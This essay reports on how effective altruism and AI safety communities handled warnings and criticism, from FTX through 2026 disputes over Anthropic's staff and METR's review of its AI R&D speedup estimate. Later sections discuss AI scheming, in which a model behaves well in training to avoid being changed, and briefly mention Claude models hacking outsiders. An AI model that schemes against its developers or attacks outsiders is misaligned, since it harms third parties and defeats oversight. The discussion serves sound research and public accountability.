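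Effective Ventures, the parent organization of the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* (2023) reports that the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the organization knew of the fraud. The lead investigator, a former federal prosecutor, confirmed this in the comments. He added that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues had testified at the trial that only they and Bankman-Fried knew of the fraud.

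This finding addresses a serious suspicion about the theft, but TIME had raised a different concern. People had warned the leaders about Bankman-Fried's dishonesty before the theft happened. Effective Ventures published nothing about who heard those warnings or what they did in response, saying that publication could expose confidences and waive legal privileges. The inquiry also delayed other accounts. MacAskill had a post ready in March 2023, but Mintz objected that it might influence witnesses, and MacAskill did not speak publicly for another year.

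### Where the correction failed

People noticed the problem early and reported it to those in charge, though not everyone with concerns spoke up. One early employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's influence and his friendship with MacAskill discouraged people from doing so, especially if they hoped to work in the movement. The leaders had still heard enough to ask questions, but the problem went uncorrected because they took the reports as one side of a personal quarrel.

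When a group judges its critics as a bloc, it gives little weight to how many there are. Four executives and about half of Alameda's staff had quit, yet they counted for little more than one witness. A senior member of the movement told TIME that some leaders also distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics during her time at the Centre. But several of the charges could be checked without relying on her word. Company papers would show who owned Alameda, and an accountant could compare its trades with what it had told investors. Although the leaders had no right to see Alameda's books, Bankman-Fried sat on the Centre's board, and the other members could have asked him for the ownership papers.

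The people who left Alameda had claimed both that it would fail and that its chief executive, Bankman-Fried, lied. When Alameda and FTX then made a fortune, he seemed vindicated, and many people gave up both claims. One former employee wrote in 2023 that he had "conceded epistemic defeat" because his gloomy predictions had proved so wrong. The profits were good evidence against the prediction of failure, but they had little bearing on whether Bankman-Fried told investors the truth.

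MacAskill also points out that by 2022 some of Bankman-Fried's old opponents were advising his fund, taking its grants or trading on his exchange. A commenter replied that this was meaningless, because people had a financial reason to stay close to FTX. That is a fair objection to the evidence from grants, but a weaker one for those who kept a large share of their own savings on FTX, since they must have thought the money was safe there.

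Money may have affected the leaders too. A person who had worked with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich. That may explain the decisions of 2022, but trust in a fellow member better explains the first reactions in 2018, when Alameda was losing money and half its staff had left. MacAskill now thinks he was too quick to assume that people who seemed to be on "the EA team" were honest. Bankman-Fried was a vegan who worked most weekends and planned to give nearly everything away, and members of a movement built around doing good may find it especially easy to mistake such dedication for integrity.

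Other doubts arose later, but nobody pooled them. A commenter on MacAskill's post had estimated in November 2021 that FTX had a 10% chance per year of losing customers' funds, though he expected hacks or bad investments rather than fraud. He advised the FTX Future Fund to leave FTX out of its name, and he told one person about several worrying signs. When he checked later, that person had forgotten most of them. He doubted that much of this reached MacAskill, whom many people saw as a supporter of Bankman-Fried. The commenter had lowered his estimate to 5% by March 2022, and he lost some of his savings in the collapse.

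The 2018 warnings were a good reason not to lend Bankman-Fried the movement's reputation. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried, and texted "Very much so!" when Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried. Taking the warnings more seriously in 2018 would not have exposed the fraud, which prosecutors say began in 2019, and none of the people who gave the warnings foresaw it.

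### Whether politeness hid the fraud

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks that norms against insults helped to protect Bankman-Fried. He and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, discussed this in a written dialogue on the site. Alfour had earlier asked Habryka to delete some hostile comments under a post by an OpenAI employee. One of them rewrote the post as if it came from the tobacco company Philip Morris.

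Habryka said he had found Bankman-Fried "pretty sketch" before the collapse. Calling Bankman-Fried a fraud or a sociopath would have sounded insulting but been correct, and Habryka thought that discussing those possibilities openly would have helped a lot. He argued more generally that making some truths taboo distorts the rest of a group's thinking. He therefore tolerates a clumsy or aggressive comment if its author would otherwise say nothing, but not aggression about something people can easily discuss calmly.

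Alfour agreed that insults can be accurate and that someone's character is sometimes the right subject. But he thought people who accuse a company of faking its concern for safety should give evidence, and should not make the accusation under a post about something else. He also disliked that low-effort accusations get more attention than the replies that refute them. He had suspected that the moderators allowed the sarcasm because it targeted OpenAI, a suspicion that a published rule might have prevented.

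Arithmetic supports Alfour's concern about loose accusations. Suppose 20 of 1,000 company founders are frauds, and former colleagues publicly accuse 16 of them, along with 98 honest founders who are merely unpleasant to work for. Then 14% of the accusations are true, which is enough to justify an audit. If accusations become so easy to make that colleagues accuse all 20 frauds and 392 honest founders, only 5% are true. The community has now named every fraud, but it has more than three times as many accusations to check and more reason to ignore each one.

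The events at Alameda support Habryka's view only in part. In 2018 the accusers called Bankman-Fried a liar in their planning document and took their complaints to the movement's leaders, so they were not too polite. Politeness might explain why so little of this became public, but so might fear for their careers or the risks of sharing confidential information. Calling him a "sociopath" would also have started an argument about his psychology. A statement that he had promised to own only 40% of the firm but registered all of it as his would have been just as damaging, and the company's papers could have confirmed or refuted it. To catch the next fraud, a forum should protect accusations like that, however rude they sound, and ask anyone who posts only a label for the facts behind it.

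### What might have worked

A written record would have helped most with the dispute about what MacAskill heard. If Mac Aulay had filed a dated complaint listing her charges, nobody would now have to choose between her friends' memories and MacAskill's. A file would also have kept the doubts raised in 2018 and 2021 in one place, even if the people who heard them forgot.

The complaint would have had no obvious recipient. One reader commented on MacAskill's post that nobody seemed to have been responsible for checking on Bankman-Fried. Another had taken some concerns to the Centre's community health team but found it short of resources, and a third thought that team handled problems between individuals rather than judging businesses. Beckstead had a reason to investigate Bankman-Fried once he was running the FTX Future Fund, but by then he worked for him. Aviation-style no-blame reporting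 would not have covered these charges either, because it excludes deliberate wrongdoing.

FTX's treatment of employees who complained shows why the recipient of a warning must be independent. Brett Harrison, who ran its US exchange, made a written complaint in April 2022. According to CoinDesk (2023), he said he was told to retract it and apologize, or he would lose his job and Bankman-Fried would destroy his professional reputation. He refused. FTX fired another employee, in its legal department, who had raised concerns about Alameda's lack of controls.

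Governance checks would have worked even if nobody had complained. MacAskill thinks pooling people's opinions of Bankman-Fried might have helped a little, but that knowing FTX had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer would have helped much more. West likewise prefers routine checks to a system that waits for warning signs and then debates them until someone is nearly certain. Donors are also unlikely to take offense at questions that a charity asks every large donor.

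These checks would have had to be specific. FTX had passed an audit and attracted well-known investors, which reassured even the forecaster who had been worried in 2021. But a commenter under West's post noted that the auditors had not examined the company's internal controls. A charity satisfied by the audit might have had doubts if it had also asked who sat on FTX's board, or who kept customers' money apart from Alameda's.

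### What Effective Ventures changed

Effective Ventures paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It also announced that its projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the career advice group 80,000 Hours, would become separate organizations with their own boards. Eleven months before the collapse, Cremer had called for breaking up the movement's large funding bodies, but this change split up only the organizations that spend the money.

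The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, ended its own inquiry into Effective Ventures in May 2024. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* reports that the commission found the trustees had acted diligently after the collapse. A commenter under *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* was still frustrated that a movement that criticizes other charities as ineffective had lacked basic controls at one of its core organizations. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the Effective Ventures board over its actions before and after the collapse, called for an outside investigation with public findings. The organization's US chief executive doubted that such an investigation would uncover enough to justify the cost.

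Staff at Effective Ventures can now report concerns to the boards anonymously or approach several people, some with few ties to the movement. The organization also began running background checks on anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Its US chief executive thought these checks would probably have missed Bankman-Fried's fraud, because the search tool relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct. But Effective Ventures also started to give more weight to judgments of a donor's character, the kind of evidence Alameda's former staff had offered in 2018.

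## Whether people who fear AI should work at AI companies

Sam Bankman-Fried hid what he was doing, and company documents could have exposed him. People who join an AI company while warning that AI could kill everyone hide much less, and their fiercest critics often share their fear. The two sides disagree about whether anyone with that fear should take such a job and how to treat those who do.

### An accusation of lying

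In 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture accused much of the AI safety community of lying. In their essay "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", they described meeting many people who privately wanted to stop all progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In public, these people backed weaker measures because they feared that an extreme demand would reduce their influence.

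The essay's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company commits to certain safeguards as its models become more capable. Leahy and Gabe thought safety researchers praised these policies much more loudly than they admitted wanting a halt. Companies could then present a halt as a fringe idea, and people often told the pair that most of the community opposed one.

If they were right, politicians misunderstood what AI safety researchers believed. But they didn't say how many people were involved, and they defined lying very broadly, as hiding one's beliefs in a way that predictably misleads others, whatever the intention. They also let suspects clear themselves easily, by writing publicly that in a saner world AGI progress would stop.

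The most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that people don't normally call this lying, and that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. Another reader complained that a point about wording had drawn more votes than anything about stopping AI. Both readers had a point. Campaigning for a second-best policy deceives nobody, but someone who privately wants a halt misinforms a minister by saying that AI safety researchers don't want one. Because Leahy and Gabe called both of these lying, readers could answer the weaker charge and ignore the stronger one.

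Habryka and OliviaJ discussed the stronger charge in a written dialogue, *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. OliviaJ, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year before moving to Washington, agreed that people who conceal their beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else. But talk of lying and cowardice seemed wrong to OliviaJ after seeing how policy staff worked. Explaining how AI might take over takes a long time, and OliviaJ was often tempted to mention it briefly and move on to terrorism or biological weapons. OliviaJ had also heard secondhand that a congressional office took someone less seriously for mentioning extinction.

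Habryka sympathized with people who didn't volunteer their fears, but not with those who hid them or asked others to. Some people in AI policy had asked OliviaJ to play down their friendship, so answering honestly would have seemed disloyal. Habryka thought the FTX fraud gave the public good reason to want to know about such connections, and he feared a severe backlash if they came out later. He also cited a policy expert who told a senator he didn't know how likely or how soon an AI apocalypse was. Habryka took this as evasion, although it could have been an honest answer.

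OliviaJ and Habryka had each noticed the problem independently of the essay. OliviaJ used to make a very similar complaint, and Habryka blamed policy specialists for advising people for years to keep quiet about extinction. In his account, people began ignoring that advice after FTX collapsed, and the public warnings that followed finally influenced governments. He also offered a rival explanation, that nobody would have listened before ChatGPT.

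Habryka also distrusted the essay's authors. He said Alfour's request to delete the hostile comments about OpenAI was meant to protect diplomacy with the company, though OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different story from Conjecture. If Habryka was right, the authors had played the kind of inside game they condemned, but that doesn't affect whether other people were hiding their views. Habryka seems to have treated the two questions separately. In their later dialogue, "habryka and Alfour", Alfour was surprised that Habryka considered LessWrong a good place for the essay.

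OliviaJ was disappointed that commenters dwelt on Conjecture's hostility and said little about whether people should be more open. Two other quarrels in the same few weeks had gone the same way. OliviaJ thought the accusers in each had great points but framed them as a question of immorality, sounded overconfident and were partly settling personal grudges. Habryka and OliviaJ also discussed publishing a guide to who was who in AI policy. Habryka feared it would make him many enemies, and OliviaJ feared it might spoil good plans.

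### Joe Carlsmith joins Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith did roughly what the 2023 essay had called for, and people condemned him anyway. In November 2025, after nearly seven years of writing about AI risk at Open Philanthropy, he announced that he was moving to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought Anthropic might cause the disaster, and that a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence yet.

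Carlsmith still thought the job might be the best way for him to help. A model that faithfully followed badly written instructions could cause a catastrophe, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. He had also written about AI companies from a distance for years and wanted to see how they worked. He acknowledged the serious objection that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, which better instructions would do little to prevent. He then went through the more general arguments against safety researchers taking such jobs.

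| Objection | Carlsmith's answer |
|---|---|
| AI companies do more harm than good | Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he was not sure, and some people do good work inside harmful institutions |
| Safety advocates should restrain the companies from outside | Someone also has to learn how to make AI safe, and companies can support restraint by sharing evidence of danger |
| Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people | This is a real cost, which he accepted |
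| Employees can't speak freely | Anthropic would approve only what he wrote about his work there, though informal pressure might still affect him |
| Colleagues and pay distort judgment | He would stay in touch with outsiders and make sure he could afford to leave, but some risk remained |
| Joining suggests approval of the company | He published his disagreements with it |

Joe Carlsmith's answer about pay is the least reassuring, because Pronin's research showed that people are bad at detecting their own bias by looking inward. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he felt comfortable taking shares in the company at all. If his work ever suggested that Anthropic should stop training or releasing a model, he could lose a lot of money by saying so. The question concerned his motives, but he could answer it, or turn down the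 shares, without anyone having to judge his character.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the objections Carlsmith raised were much stronger than his answers, and concluded that he was straining to justify a job he knew "deep down" was unconscionable. Someone replied that Carlsmith probably just weighed the arguments differently. The critic also made a more useful point, that Carlsmith could have worked against the companies, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. Carlsmith had said he would not go into his alternatives, so readers could not tell whether he had considered this. Among users who voted on whether they agreed with the critic, 16 disagreed and 3 agreed. One user suggested that those who disagreed were rejecting the claim about Carlsmith's conscience as well as the argument.

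Another commenter asked whether investors would replace Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, if he tried to drop out of the race. The commenter noted that, as of November 2024, a trust meant to serve the public controlled three of the company's five board seats, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust. The answer would help test Carlsmith's case, which depended partly on Anthropic being willing to stop when it should.

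Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, called Carlsmith a "sellout". She shared the worry about money, but the label contained no argument for him to answer.

### The case for condemnation

Elmore explained her position more fully when she left the Effective Altruism Forum. She said she had been a hypocrite for telling people they couldn't change AI companies from within while she tried to change effective altruism from within. She said she would no longer be friends with anyone who worked for an AI company, or go to parties where she had to be nice to them. She thought forum members should be ashamed of their complicity. But AI company employees could still contact her to pass on damaging information or get help leaving.

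The main argument for this policy is that stigma changes behavior. A researcher with a job offer from Anthropic can expect high pay, interesting work and the respect of many friends. If some of those friends would stop seeing her, the job becomes less attractive, even if no argument has changed her mind. One forum user who did not share Elmore's overall view agreed that fear of social risk was the main reason so few people openly opposed working at these companies. If so, ordinary politeness already helps the companies, and Elmore was resisting a pressure that most people no longer noticed.

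The argument about money is stronger for AI companies than for most employers. In September 2026, Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so many employees stood to become rich if development continued. Critics often cite the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something if his salary depends on his not understanding it. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that such a person may just have a convenient blind spot, without lying even to himself.

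Politeness can also hide how serious the situation is. OliviaJ had noticed that policy experts often talked about balancing innovation and safety, and that they did not sound like people who thought everyone might die. An outsider who sees someone predict extinction and then have dinner with the people who would cause it may reasonably conclude that the prediction is insincere. A LessWrong commenter argued similarly in 2026 that nobody will believe a person's alarm if that person can't call the people responsible their enemies.

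Elmore's policy also had drawbacks. One reader, who had given PauseAI $30,000 partly because of her earlier posts, told her that writing off people like him was a bad idea. Another quoted a survey of forum users in which only 5% wanted to accelerate AI, while 39% wanted either to pause it now or never to build AGI. A third replied that this missed her point. Elmore was mainly accusing people who saw a serious chance of extinction but stayed friendly with the companies anyway, and an opinion survey can't measure how many people do that.

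### The case against condemnation

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argued that hostile talk makes catastrophe more likely, because two groups that expect to destroy each other have little reason to look for a deal that would suit both. In the post's example, Alice becomes convinced that Bob wants the exact opposite of everything she wants. If that were true, no agreement could help both of them, so she stops looking for one, and Bob now has reason to think the worst of her. A false belief that the other side is acting in bad faith can come true this way, much as in Kennedy and Pronin's conflict spiral.

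The post's public example was a message from Eliezer Yudkowsky to Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War. Yudkowsky wrote that AI company leaders would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. The post expressed doubt about this claim and surprise that so few people questioned whether saying it would help. A commenter thought Yudkowsky was really addressing political leaders in general and warning them about a conflict that AI leaders had already started.

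Condemnation may also drive away the people it is meant to persuade. One commenter wrote that AI researchers who don't think of themselves as evil are less likely to listen to people who call them evil. Another feared that calling researchers murderers would discourage others from trying to talk to them. A third offered to talk kindly with anyone who was working to make AI more capable, or considering doing so, and explain why they shouldn't.

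One participant in the discussion said that people building something likely to destroy humanity were enemies if they would not stop voluntarily. He was not trying to persuade them, because he thought companies could always find someone else to take the money, and he wanted a movement to stop them by other means. If companies can easily replace their researchers, offending one does little harm, but persuading one to quit does little good. Stigma would then have to work by rousing the public or preventing companies from filling jobs at all. If some researchers are hard to replace, persuading them matters more and insulting them does more harm.

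Stigma could also change who takes the jobs. Suppose 40 safety researchers would accept a job at a company with 20 openings. Half would go public about a serious danger, and half would keep quiet. The company can't tell them apart, so it would hire about 10 of each. Now suppose stigma deters 15 of the researchers who would speak out and only 5 of the others, because the first group cares more about what critics think. The company still fills every job, but only 5 of its new hires would warn the public. Stigma would have the opposite effect if it mostly deterred people who wanted money and status. Nobody in these disputes had figures on whom it deters.

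Another commenter compared hatred of AI developers to hatred of scientists who work on vaccines or GM crops. Someone replied that accomplished scientists do not think vaccines could kill everyone, but some think AI could. That is a fair point about the evidence, but people who tore up GM crops were also sure they were preventing a disaster, so certainty alone does not justify treating opponents as enemies.

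Some of the post's advice conflicts with honesty. In its first example of good behavior, someone privately asks Alice whether two leaders hate each other, and she says either that she isn't sure or that she would rather they answered for themselves. If she knows that they do, only the second answer is honest. A commenter gave the relationship between Amodei and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as a real example. Governments invite both men to summits, and experts write plans that assume they can cooperate. If they can't, people need to know, even if it is unpleasant to say. Another reader argued that warning someone about an enemy can also help if the hostility is real and only one side has noticed it.

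### Resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning on September 7, 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

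Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed him publicly within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Both statements could have hurt a company that was about to sell shares, so they are harder to explain by self-interest than reassurances would be. Some outsiders still treat all such warnings as a corporate plot.

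Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, so he could confirm Coxon's account as a current insider. Someone who thinks staying is complicit could answer that his presence also makes the company look more responsible than it is. Joe Benton, who had worked under him, gives a reason to believe Hubinger's alarm was sincere. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton says that Hubinger had studied these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made anyone rich.

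Benton had left Anthropic two weeks before writing this and was about to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. He didn't accuse his former colleagues of bad faith. He thought many of them wanted to do what was right but felt trapped, believing that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. He thought society could choose to hold progress at its present pace, but doubted that politicians would act while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening. In his view, an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He proposed outside assessment and compulsory reporting of accidents and near misses.

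In October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. He began by describing his own mistake, which was to play down colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm (Bengio, 2026). He called this motivated reasoning, and said he had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that someone would fix it in time. He changed his mind when ChatGPT came out and he saw how far the technology had advanced.

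Bengio said he did not mean to judge those who stayed, and acknowledged that they had real reasons, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the AI race enough, partly because it could conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and kept their heads down. On this account, their main mistake was believing that nobody could stop the race, rather than misjudging how dangerous AI is. That belief is difficult to test from inside one of the companies taking part.

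Bengio had a stake in the outcome too. He had founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI, and he told readers that it needed "people like you". Governments had just committed more than $200 million to it. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but critics who dismissed an Anthropic employee for having a stake could dismiss him for the same reason.

### A former employee on Anthropic's distrust of its rivals

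The letters of September and October were mostly about the danger of AI, but Shaya Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) was about Anthropic's opinion of itself. Zarkesh, who had joined the company in October 2024 and later led one of its research infrastructure teams, argued that Anthropic's sincere belief in its own good intentions had made it less able to see good intentions elsewhere.

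According to Zarkesh, Anthropic justified building frontier models by saying it did not trust anyone else to lead. That justification would weaken if its competitors turned out to care about safety, so he thought the company had an incentive to keep a low opinion of them, especially of Altman and OpenAI. Employees who saw themselves as altruists also had a personal reason to do so, because otherwise they would have to admit that their work might be making the world worse. Zarkesh did not recognize how much he had been reasoning this way until he left and had hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media.

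Zarkesh's main example was OpenAI's publication of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Companies normally guard these figures closely, but OpenAI published them as a possible basis for an agreement to slow down. He saw this as an act of good faith, though he acknowledged that OpenAI might also expect such an agreement to favor it. He worried that Anthropic would find reasonable objections to this or any other proposal, and that even its own staff would struggle to distinguish those objections from a wish to stay ahead.

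This is one person's testimony, and his account of the company's incentives is an interpretation. He gave no example of a meeting in which Anthropic dismissed a rival's safety work as a tactic. He also credited the company with sacrifices such as delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work. His theory is also hard to refute if even good objections can be explained as self-interest. Zarkesh himself called perplexity only a very rough guide to how much harm a model can do, so even a company with no wish to stay ahead might object to relying on it.

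### How METR corrected Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR has reviewed several sections of them. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys.

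The next report came out in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its safety policy sets a threshold where AI assistance doubles the pace at which models improve, so speedups just below and just above that threshold could have different consequences. Readers had no way to check the figure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, one blogger welcomed how much the company had disclosed, assuming it was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

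METR didn't have to make that assumption, because Anthropic gave it inside access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR also read a private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

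METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

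Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, but it led readers to underestimate the speedup. Leahy and Gabe would probably have called that lying if Anthropic could have predicted this effect. METR corrected the impression with a number and did not have to decide whether anyone had meant to mislead.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the increase. The estimate is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

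The result also corrected the expectations of people who were worried about AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. These people had no obvious reason to play down the danger. They lacked the company's data, and feeling more shame or showing more courage would not have given it to them.

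Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic therefore did not concede that its August wording was wrong. An earlier version of the filing had said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, so it is unclear how much METR's findings influenced the decision.

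METR's access also had limits. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could say when material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. An earlier, lighter review had worse terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, although it redacted nothing and they did not change their conclusions.

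ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the estimated speedup with Amodei's appeals for slower progress. Readers may see hypocrisy, or a chief executive asking for rules that would also bind his rivals. The estimate is equally useful to readers with either view.

### Which errors moral pressure brought to light

Public criticism got Anthropic to admit some mistakes. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety, listed nine of its actions that seemed at odds with its stated values. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply. Amodei called the criticism honest and constructive, and thought something would be wrong if a company that size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. He defended most of the actions but accepted that the company could have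 handled three of them better. One was a letter to Congress in which the company blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders.

Calvin based his moral case on particular documents and decisions, so Amodei could accept some items and dispute others. Amodei could not have done that with a word like "sellout". Calvin's list got an admission from Amodei, but Anthropic had already backed away from the letter, so the list did not first expose the mistake.

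Moral pressure was more effective at getting people to say what they already knew. Coxon's resignation prompted Hubinger and Marks, safety leaders at Anthropic, to say publicly that they agreed with him about the danger. The 2023 essay had demanded this kind of openness, but its influence is hard to separate from that of later events, including several years of rapid progress in AI. Concern inside the companies was already public by the time Coxon left, because more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow AI development.

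Bengio credited a new product with exposing his motivated reasoning, and Zarkesh credited leaving the company and talking to people outside it. Neither credited condemnation. They may have left out their critics' influence, since few people like to say that an insult changed their minds. Bengio wondered whether the world would be better off if he had listened to earlier warnings, but he described those warnings as arguments and mentioned no attack on his character.

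The error in the August report came to light because outsiders had access to Anthropic. Coxon's resignation can't have prompted METR's investigation, which took 11 weeks and ended in October, so it must have begun by mid-August, about three weeks before he quit. Earlier criticism may have made Anthropic more willing to admit outsiders, and Benton took a job checking the companies from outside as a matter of conscience. But most of METR's best evidence remains redacted, so readers who want to know how fast Anthropic is moving still have to trust the people who saw that evidence.

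## Two technical claims by AI safety researchers and how they met criticism

METR corrected Anthropic's account of its own speed by examining the company's data. Critics have also disputed several technical claims by AI safety researchers. In one dispute, about human values, the two sides still disagree over what the original claim was. In another, about the AI 2027 forecast, a critic who called the work "bad" got an error fixed and received $500 for it.

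### Whether it would be hard to give an AI human values

Early writers on AI risk often described a machine that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined asking a mindless wish-granting device to get your mother out of a burning building. The device blows up the building, which throws her clear but kills her. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," because any short instruction leaves out something people care about.

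In October 2023 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that language models are evidence against part of this case. GPT-4 gives a sensible answer when asked whether blowing up the building is a good way to rescue the mother. Developers can therefore get a usable description of human values by asking a model, and Barnett thought the early texts had treated producing one as a major part of the problem. He did not say that alignment was solved, or that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people.

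Yudkowsky and others on MIRI's side replied that understanding values was never the hard part. They had worried about making an AI act on those values, which Yudkowsky said was different from getting them "into the AI's predictive model". An AI could understand what people want without acting on it, just as a con artist can understand what a victim wants.

Older texts contain support for both sides. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed an AI that tries to make people happy by putting electrodes in their brains. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," he wrote, but it would still pursue the goal its programmers had given it. Nate Soares of MIRI made the same point in "The Value Learning Problem", warning that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". These passages support MIRI's reply.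 But Bostrom also wrote that "identifying and codifying our own final goals is difficult", and Barnett thought language models had reduced that difficulty.

The reply correctly describes what MIRI expected a powerful AI to know, but it only partly answers Barnett, who was asking how hard it would be to write the goal down. Yudkowsky later added a note to the 2007 essay complaining that people were misrepresenting it as a prediction that AI would fail to understand human values. His complaint is about accuracy and doesn't necessarily imply that anyone lied. Neither he nor Barnett gave up his reading. Barnett later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, which opponents can cite as a motive, but the argument about GPT-4 came first and anyone can read the old texts.

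### Counting arguments for scheming

The second exchange was about why an AI might scheme against its developers. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form of a common argument, in which an X is much more likely than a Y if there are many more Xs and no strong reason to expect a Y. In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to scheming. An AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training to avoid being changed, while only a narrow set of goals would make it behave well sincerely. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% under certain conditions.

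Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized this argument in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't learn. A network trained to label photographs as cats or dogs could label 20 new ones in more than a million ways, only one of them entirely correct. Someone who considered every labeling equally likely would expect the network to do no better than chance, yet trained networks usually do far better. Belrose and Pope concluded that the counting argument gave no reason to expect scheming, and put the chance that it would arise by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

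Critics of the essay answered that it should have given simple solutions more weight in its count, because training favors them. A simple rule for recognizing cats, for example, also works on new photographs. On this view, whether scheming is likely depends on whether it is also a simple solution, which nobody knows. Another commenter objected that engineers had worked for years to stop networks from memorizing their training data, so their success is weak evidence about a problem that people haven't yet solved.

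Carlsmith welcomed the essay and said that arguments about scheming had received "way too little direct attention". His report had already separated a strict version of the argument, in which every goal is equally likely, from a looser one, in which the number of possible schemers is only a reason to take scheming seriously. A commenter who thought both versions weak agreed that the looser one was stronger. By the end of the exchange, it was clear which version people were defending, but they had not agreed on a probability.

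### What models did in 2025 and 2026

Companies now rely on models' ability to understand ordinary language, which Barnett described. Anthropic uses a long document in plain English to tell Claude how to behave, and Carlsmith joined the company to work on it. The document would be pointless if Claude could not understand it, and users mostly get the helpful behavior it describes.

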